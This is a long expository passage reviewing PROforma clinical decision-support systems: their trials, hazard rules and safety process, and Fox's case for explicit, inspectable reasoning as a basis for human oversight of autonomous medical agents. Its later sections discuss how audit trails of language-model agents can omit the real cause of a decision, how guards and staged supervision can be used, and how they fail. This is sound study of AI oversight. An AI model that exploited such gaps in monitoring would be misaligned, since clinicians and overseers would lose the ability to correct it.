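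Each of these programs supported a single decision. Breast cancer care contains about 65 points at which a mistake could harm the patient. Fox and colleagues calculated that, if errors were independent, a 1% error rate at each point would leave only about half of patients with faultless care. They therefore argued for supporting a whole sequence of decisions, which requires PROforma's plans as well as its arguments.

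Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, tested this idea with TADS, a program for clinics that assess suspected breast cancer in one visit. It covered four linked decisions: the patient's genetic risk, which scans to order, which biopsy to perform and what to do next. Twenty-four breast clinicians each worked through five hypothetical cases with advice from TADS and five without it, all adapted from real cases. Without advice, 60 of 120 cases contained at least one departure from the guidelines, compared with 16 of 120 with it. Potentially critical errors fell from 16 to one.

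TADS could hardly give bad advice in this experiment. Its 125 arguments and facts came from the guidelines, and a panel of four consultants had reviewed them. The program matched the panel's recommendation on every decision in the test cases, and the clinicians were judged against those same recommendations. LISA had a similar advantage, since its trial measured agreement with the protocol that the program contained. Such trials show that clinicians follow a guideline more closely when a computer applies it to the patient in front of them. They provide little evidence of how clinicians would react to wrong advice. The RAGs trial gives a small reason for concern, because Emery and colleagues found that doctors rarely ignored the program and that most of their mistakes with it began with a data-entry error.

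Fox was a co-author of all four trials. The developers' involvement doesn't invalidate the results, and both Emery and Patkar balanced the order of the cases so that practice wouldn't favour one method. But developers who test their own system also choose the task, the comparison and the standard of success. None of the four trials followed real patients to see whether better decisions improved their health.

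In 2012, Patkar and colleagues examined a system for the teams of specialists who plan breast cancer treatment. Fox reports that the system's recommendations complied with best practice significantly more often than the team did alone. This result compares the software with the team, and a program written from guidelines has an obvious advantage on a test of compliance with them.

### Evidence from real patients

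The best evidence of a benefit to patients comes from a trial of Retrogram, which InferMed developed for the drug company Roche to advise on HIV treatment. The trial, called HAVANA, ran at several centres and measured viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Giving doctors the genetic profile of the virus improved their decisions, and when Retrogram interpreted the profile for them, many more patients reached the target viral load. In 2006 Fox and colleagues considered this the most definitive trial of any PROforma application.

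RAGs also led to a trial in ordinary practice, though with a different program. In *The GRAIDS Trial*, Emery, Morris and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 45 general practice teams to receive either new software for assessing family histories or a teaching session and printed guidelines. The software drew its family trees with Cyrillic's technology, so the results can't simply be credited to PROforma. Practices with the software referred about twice as many patients to the genetics clinic (6.2 a year per 10,000 registered patients, compared with 3.2), and their referral letters were much more likely to fit the guidelines.

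When specialists at the clinic assessed the patients, however, they found no overall difference between the two groups in how many were at increased risk. Many of the patients whom the software group referred over bowel cancer met the guideline but had an ordinary level of risk. A program that follows a guideline exactly will repeat its mistakes. The earlier experiments could not have detected this problem because they treated the guideline, or a panel applying it, as correct.

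### Sixteen favourable studies and two out of seven

By 2006, Fox and colleagues had quantitative results from eight studies of PROforma applications, all positive. They calculated that this would happen by chance less than 0.4% of the time if good and bad results were equally likely. That assumption underestimates how often decision support systems succeed. In a 2005 review of 100 trials of such systems, Garg and colleagues found that clinicians' performance improved in 62 of the 97 trials that measured it, or 64%. At that rate, eight successes in a row would occur about 3% of the time, before allowing for unpublished studies with disappointing results.

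The count had risen by 2020, when Fox cited a review that had identified 16 trials in which PROforma applications outperformed clinicians. Wyatt notes that only some of the 16 studies were randomised. Sixteen is a respectable number for one language, but it includes only successes, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of unsuccessful or unpublished studies.

A rate is available for other systems of the same general kind, and it is much less flattering. Fox, Glasspool and colleagues (2010), in *Delivering clinical decision support services*, regrouped the trials in Garg's review by what each system did:

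| Type of system | Number | Number showing significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, alerts and reminders | 41 | 30 |
| Modelling and prediction | 35 | 24 |
| Finding and filtering information | 11 | 6 |
| Framing and making decisions | 7 | 2 |
| Support for complex care by several disciplines | 0 | 0 |

PROforma belongs in the fourth row, with systems that help identify and weigh options. The benefits in the table add up to 62, which matches Garg's count of improvements in clinicians' performance, so "benefit" probably means better performance by clinicians rather than healthier patients.

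Two successes out of seven is too small a sample to condemn the whole approach, since it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The grouping is also Fox's own, and Garg's nearest category, systems for diagnosis, did somewhat better, with four successes out of ten. Fox and colleagues acknowledged that success seemed to become less likely as systems grew more complex, but they put this down to a young field still learning how to build them. The PROforma trials give that explanation some support, though the support would be stronger if independent teams had obtained the same results in ordinary clinics.

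### How much autonomy the trials tested

In the trials of CAPSULE, RAGs, LISA and TADS, the software advised and a clinician decided. TADS marked its recommended options with green ticks and the others with red crosses, and the clinician could override it at any point. The 2012 study scored the program's recommendations separately, but none of these trials tested an agent that carried out its own decisions on patients.

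The closest thing to such a test was Black's computer simulation, a network of PROforma agents that played three general practitioners, two family history clinics and a genetics clinic. The agents decided for themselves whether to refer each simulated patient. When the general practitioners also booked a provisional appointment at the genetics clinic, the average time patients spent in queues fell from 380 steps to 247 under the best strategy. Black was studying how agents could coordinate their work, and the queuing times don't measure whether the agents referred the right patients.

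### Use, upkeep and authorship

PROforma has been used outside the laboratory. General practitioners in New Zealand used it in a national programme covering common conditions such as childhood asthma, and in Britain it ran a symptom checker for the National Health Service. InferMed was successful enough for the publisher Elsevier to buy it in 2015. Fox also co-founded Deontics, which by 2020 had installed a system for assessing COVID-19 patients in the emergency department of a Liverpool hospital. OpenClinical, a non-profit company founded in 2003, publishes PROforma models for anyone to inspect and criticise. By March 2022 it offered more than 50 models and had joined the portfolio of Oxford University Innovation, the university's commercialisation company.

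Somebody still has to write each model and keep it up to date. Fox, Khan and colleagues (2020) report in *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* that an experienced modeller, advised by clinicians, took about three weeks to turn published guidance on COVID-19 into 46 definitions of data items and eight main decisions. That is fast for a new disease, but the model was incomplete and the guidance had already changed significantly by the time they described it. Reusing parts of the model saved some work. A later version for general practitioners kept the diagnostic decision unchanged but replaced the decision about when to escalate a patient's care with three new ones.

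Connecting a model to a hospital's computers can take more work than writing it. Deontics found this in Liverpool, where it had to integrate its system with the electronic patient records. PROforma doesn't comply with the common standards for medical codes and rules, which may add to the difficulty. Fox and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that one language with a single set of rules is better than an improvised mixture of notations.

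They hoped that machine learning would eventually reduce the labour by using patients' records to adjust the weights of arguments and suggest new rules. Language models could reduce it more directly. They can write code from a prose description, so they could draft a guideline's tasks, candidates and arguments from the published text. But interpreting the guideline would still be hard. When Sutton and colleagues worked through the British guideline on high blood pressure, they found ambiguities that only a clinician could settle, and a language model might resolve one with a plausible guess that nobody noticed. TADS needed four senior consultants to check its 125 arguments and facts, and a machine-written draft would need at least as careful a review.

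## Explicit structure and human oversight: Fox's case and its test, 1990s to 2026

In the trials of TADS and similar programs, a clinician could reject any advice that looked wrong. That protection disappears in autonomous mode, where the software carries out its decisions without a person approving each one. Fox worked on this problem from the early 1990s. He argued that people can oversee an agent more easily if it bases its decisions on explicit arguments that they can read and challenge.

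### The RED project

Fox set up the Rigorously Engineered Decisions (RED) project to design decision software for settings where mistakes can be fatal. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, described it as a three-year project costing £1.3 million, with money from a British government programme on safety-critical systems. Fox's laboratory was to build an application for cancer care, and Lloyd's Register was to build one for assessing the safety of ships and nuclear power stations. A law firm, Masons, studied who would be liable for bad advice. Fox later told Muehlhauser (2014), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *John Fox on AI safety*, that he had wanted a general design for autonomous agents that would be at least as competent, and so as trustworthy, as people doing comparable work.

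The project had to deal with a problem that *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (Fox, Hammond and colleagues, 1994) called "consequential safety". A program's advice can be unsafe even when its knowledge base contains no demonstrable errors and it runs as intended, because medical knowledge is incomplete and doctors may not know where it stops applying. The GRAIDS trial later provided a mild example, in which software correctly followed a referral guideline but sent many patients at ordinary risk to a genetics clinic.

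### Safety rules for cancer drugs

One of RED's approaches was to give the software general knowledge about hazards, separate from its knowledge of any one treatment. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, 1994) describes how this was done for OaSiS, a program that helped doctors follow treatment protocols in cancer trials. A clinic might use as many as 40 protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. Hammond and colleagues analysed many of them, consulted clinical and pharmacy staff, and wrote rules that could apply to any drug. The examples below date from 1994 and are not current medical guidance.

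| Purpose | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a side effect | Add an action that helps avoid a hazardous effect of necessary treatment | Give fluids before chemotherapy that causes vomiting |
| Warn about mistakes | Issue a warning if performing a necessary action incorrectly would be hazardous | Infuse piroxantrone slowly, because of the risk of seizures |
| Avoid extra harm | Do not add an action that worsens a hazardous effect of necessary treatment, if there is an alternative | Avoid the antibiotic gentamicin during treatment with cisplatin |
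| Protect the benefit | Do not add an action that weakens necessary treatment, if it is unnecessary or has an alternative | Avoid aspirin during treatment with interferon |

OaSiS let doctors change the treatment it recommended, and the rules served to check their changes. Suppose a doctor adds gentamicin to a plan that includes cisplatin. The rule against extra harm has five conditions:

1. Cisplatin is a necessary part of the plan.
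2. Cisplatin can damage the kidneys.
3. Kidney damage is potentially hazardous.
4. Gentamicin makes the damage worse or more likely.
5. Another antibiotic would work without this effect.

If all five hold, the doctor's change fails the check and the program should replace it with something safer. Here the software oversees the doctor, whereas people who discuss AI oversight usually mean humans overseeing the software.

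CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, records a proposal for a European project to combine the domino model with these rules. The proposal described the rules as a technique for hazards that nobody can foresee, which is only partly right, because they can't catch an effect that nobody has discovered or entered. They can catch a dangerous combination that no designer thought of. For example, nobody has to write a specific rule about gentamicin and cisplatin, as long as the knowledge base records what each drug does to the kidneys.

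The fifth condition also leaves a gap. If no other antibiotic would work, the rule produces no objection, although the danger to the kidneys is the same. The doctor may be right to go ahead but would presumably still want a warning, and a designer would have to notice the gap and add the warning.

The first version of the rules couldn't represent the order of events over time, or the difference between what a protocol permits and what it requires. Hammond and colleagues therefore experimented with a richer logic with separate operators for "safe", "authorised", "preferred" and "obligatory". Separating "safe" from "authorised" is useful for supervision because an agent can conclude that a drug is safe and still lack the authority to give it.

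### From safety rules to a safety process

In 2000 Fox and Subrata Das published *Safe and Sound*, a book about AI in hazardous settings that covered PROforma, safety and the formal logic behind both. Fox (2001), in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, explained that they chose logic programming because they wanted formal foundations strong enough to provide "some guarantees of quality and integrity". These guarantees apply to the software and to the internal consistency of its knowledge. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, acknowledged that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base clinically complete or objectively correct.

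They therefore proposed a safety process to go with the software. Developers would begin with a brief hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which using the system could lead to harm. This would place the system at one of four levels of risk. At the highest level, the advice could itself cause harm, for example by recommending a drug that the patient must not take. At the lowest, neither use nor misuse could have any identifiable effect on a patient's health. For all but the lowest level, the process could continue as follows:

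1. Analyse the hazards in full. Each one gives the designers an obligation to deal with it.
2. Change the design to meet these obligations, and test that it does.
3. Write a "safety case", which lists the hazards and design changes and argues that the changes are necessary or sufficient.
4. Keep a record of data, decisions and orders while the system is in use.
5. Where practical, add "guardian" functions that flag unusual events and can intervene when a decision looks inappropriate or nobody has acted on a hazard.

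Fox and Thomson wanted the effort to be proportionate to the risk, since excessive demands would discourage people from developing useful systems. They also accepted that a patient could still come to harm even if a developer did all of this, because people may use a system in situations nobody foresaw.

### The argument for explicit structure

Fox made his fullest case for explicit structure in a 2014 conference paper with Omar Khan, *From decision support systems to autonomous agents*. The paper discussed a PROforma system that breast cancer specialists at the Royal Free Hospital in London had used at their meetings for about four years. The system advised the specialists, who made the decisions, but Fox and Khan pointed out that little more than the "flick of a switch" would let the software carry out any decision, action or plan without supervision. They expected growing financial pressure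 to allow this if the software proved safe and effective, because the meetings take up the time of many highly paid people.

They compared such a system with four established principles of medical ethics: do good, do no harm, be fair and respect the patient's right to decide. They saw no reason why it should not support the first three, but thought that it could violate the patient's right to decide. To protect that right they suggested four more principles:

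- **Intelligibility:** the agent can interact naturally and cooperatively with clinicians and patients.
- **Personalisation:** it accommodates a user's goals and preferences unless they conflict with the other principles.
- **Justifiability:** it can give an understandable rationale for every recommendation, and especially for every automated action, in as much detail as the user reasonably needs.
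- **Controllability:** the user can change its assumptions and goals, and it adapts to the changes appropriately and safely.

Fox and Khan said that one reason for basing decisions on arguments was to keep the rationale from disappearing into a "black box". Arguments also let users express their own goals and preferences and so keep control of the criteria. Fox and Khan were thus claiming that explicit structure helps people inspect and correct an agent's reasoning.

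If the rules for commitment are written down, a supervisor who knows the inputs should also be able to predict what the agent will do. This follows naturally from the design, but Fox did not claim it in the paper with Khan or in the interview. The closest statement is in *A General Architecture for Flexible Autonomous Systems*, where Dennis, Cucco and Fisher build robots and vehicles in which a separate BDI agent makes the high-level decisions. They argue that this separation makes clear where responsibility lies and which decisions the system will make.

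### Reading the reasons

In the invented case of Joan Smith, the agent's one argument against a gastric ulcer was that she took no anti-inflammatory painkillers. Suppose she actually buys ibuprofen at a supermarket and nobody recorded it. A doctor who knows this can spot the error by reading the argument and its grounds, but a ranking of diagnoses alone would not show it.

But the doctor has to know something the agent doesn't. An argument from a false record looks just as sound as one from a true record. Reading the arguments won't reveal a disease missing from the knowledge base unless the doctor happens to think of it.

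Users also need to see the reasons, and storing them explicitly doesn't ensure that they do. The National Health Service's symptom checker ran on PROforma, so it could have shown the public the arguments for each option, but its designers appear to have decided against this. Fox and Khan found the decision understandable, since many users would not want a detailed rationale and providing one would add complexity and cost. They still considered it open to debate, and worried about what would happen if healthcare agents spread without attention to patients' autonomy.

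Fox reported that Pathfinder, the COVID-19 system his group built in PROforma in 2020, could explain many aspects of its decisions but was weak at explaining its plans, including what it was doing, what it intended to do next and why. PROforma stores plans as explicitly as decisions, so Pathfinder presumably had most of the information but lacked a good way to present it. This weakness is tolerable in a system used only to advise, as Pathfinder was, although it was technically able to commit to decisions itself. The supervisor of an autonomous agent would need to know its next steps in time to stop them.

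Some evidence suggests that clinicians want explanations. In the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant in Bradford, describes trying an automated system that weans patients off ventilators. He has never left it running for more than four hours, because sooner or later it does something that makes no sense to him and that it can't explain. This is one doctor's experience, and the system may sometimes have been right when he turned it off. A good explanation might have persuaded him to leave it on, but a plausible explanation of a bad decision might have done the same.

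The TADS trial couldn't show whether displayed arguments help clinicians catch the software's errors, because the software was never wrong by the trial's own standard. It also didn't test recommendations shown without their arguments, so it couldn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the recommendations.

### Predicting the decision

Joan's case is small enough that anyone who can see the arguments can predict the effect of a correction before running the program. If the doctor corrects the record about painkillers, the argument against ulcer disappears and ulcer's score rises from 2 to 3.

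Engineers can use formal verification on some larger agents to check mathematically that they always have a stated property. Dennis and colleagues report using their design to support verification for satellites, convoys of driverless vehicles and unmanned aircraft, though the aircraft existed only in simulation. In their design, separate software simplifies the agent's task by converting sensor data into simple facts such as "too close". A proof about the agent covers what it decides given those facts. If the sensor software wrongly reports a safe distance, the agent will predictably make the wrong decision, just as a medical agent could if the patient's record were wrong.

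Prediction becomes harder as rules are added, because rules that are each correct alone can still conflict. Hammond and colleagues give an example of each half of such a conflict. One rule recommends antibiotics to help prevent infection when chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow. Another forbids some antibiotics because they add to the kidney damage from cisplatin. The rule that recommends protective treatment requires it to be compatible with the rest of the plan, but somebody has to supply the knowledge of what is compatible. The 125 arguments and facts in TADS can form 7,750 pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, but a reviewer who checks each item separately won't find the ones that interact.

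Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among parts that are working correctly. Their examples include nuclear accidents and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Explicit rules at least let a computer search for problems in advance, and Fox and Thomson recommended automatic checks for contradictions, gaps and ambiguities. Such checks are much less likely to find a hazard that the rules never mention than a contradiction between two rules.

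A full domino agent's flexibility makes it harder still to predict, because a supervisor would have to foresee the events it will respond to as well as know its rules. PROforma agents are easier to predict partly because a designer writes their tasks in advance, and the agents of Dennis and colleagues have no built-in learning. Some of the predictability that seems to come from explicit structure therefore comes from leaving out abilities that would make the agents more autonomous.

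### Changing an assumption or a goal

The agent stores the grounds for each argument, so it can revise Joan's diagnosis once the doctor corrects the record about her painkillers. This is an advantage over a program that produces only a final score, because the doctor could reject that score but would have no particular assumption to correct.

Changing a goal is harder. Suppose Joan decides that avoiding an endoscopy matters more than a quick diagnosis. The agent can take this into account if a designer has written arguments that refer to her preference. Otherwise it would have to search for another way to reach a diagnosis, and PROforma's weak handling of goals made that difficult.

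A correction also has to arrive in time. The agent can revise a belief after giving Joan a drug, but it can't take the drug back. To be controllable, the agent must therefore wait before some actions, or alert a supervisor while there is still time to object.

Fox and Khan's wording also leaves a conflict unresolved. It requires that the user be able to change the agent's assumptions and goals and that the agent adapt safely, but the agent can't fully satisfy both requirements if a doctor insists on a change that the safety rules reject. Hammond and colleagues would have the program replace an unsuitable change with a safer one. That protects the patient from a careless doctor, but it could also stop a careful doctor from correcting a mistaken rule. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the doctor or the safety rules should prevail, and explicit structure is only a way to record that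 decision.

### Who controls the switch

The "flick of a switch" applies to individual tasks, which is useful for oversight. A hospital could let an agent book return visits without approval and still require a doctor to approve every dose of chemotherapy. But the same design makes it just as easy to let the agent do every task without approval. Whether people remain in charge therefore depends on the hospital, the supplier and the law.

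Fox told Muehlhauser that he had been naïve to expect AI developers to accept a duty of care, as makers of drugs and medical equipment must. He said that commercial developers concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and that safety "always takes a back seat". He concluded that AI would probably need regulation much like that of the pharmaceutical industry, and urged researchers to help shape it.

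Fox thought existing safety techniques would help make specialist systems reliable in situations their designers could anticipate, but a system with general intelligence would face hazards they could not. He described himself as optimistic, but he saw no convincing reason to believe that available techniques could guarantee the safety of a clinical superintelligence, and he thought such guarantees might be impossible in principle. By 2014, he was treating explicit structure as one safeguard among several.

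### Agents built on language models

Many newer medical agents rely on large language models. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes them in terms of planning, action, reflection and memory. Such an agent breaks a clinical goal into steps, uses tools such as databases and calculators, evaluates the results and stores what it may need later. This loop looks much like the domino model. Dinc and Ardic also recommend safeguards that Fox would have recognised, including a clinician's approval for high-impact decisions and an audit trail of the agent's reasoning.

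The two kinds of agent differ in what that trail contains. A domino agent computes its ranking from stored arguments, so if a supervisor deletes one, the aggregation rule determines how the score changes. A language model generates its recommendation and its written reasons through the same opaque computation. Reasons it writes before answering can influence the answer, but nothing in the design ensures that they include every influence. An audit trail can therefore record every word accurately and still omit the cause of a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that high assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a system works inside, which they consider infeasible for systems that learn their behaviour from examples.

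Language models can read a doctor's notes and suggest a diagnosis that no designer entered, which is where the domino is weakest. That makes a combination attractive, and Bloomfield and Rushby favour one in which simpler, better-understood components guard the AI. In medicine, their approach might use a language model to propose candidates and draft arguments, while explicit rules like those in OaSiS determine whether the agent may commit.

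Such a guard would still need accurate facts. If the language model also extracts the patient's allergies from the notes and misses one, the guard will approve a drug it should have blocked. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard may itself need AI to detect other vehicles.

### Loosening supervision in stages

Supervision can be reduced in stages. In a hypothetical scheme, an AI prescribes for acne without a doctor's visit and can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

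Thresholds like these would provide limited evidence of safety. If no serious error occurs in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones. From the 101st patient on, a patient may already have received the wrong treatment by the time a physician sees the decision.

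Having a physician review only a sample of the AI's prescriptions may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for chemotherapy. Restricting the AI to a short list of topical treatments fits Fox and Thomson's view that safeguards should match the potential harm. Fox and Khan's principle of justifiability would also require an understandable rationale for each automated prescription. A reviewing physician can notice an odd choice of cream without one, but needs the rationale to tell whether the AI misread the patient's record or applied a bad rule that will affect later patients too.
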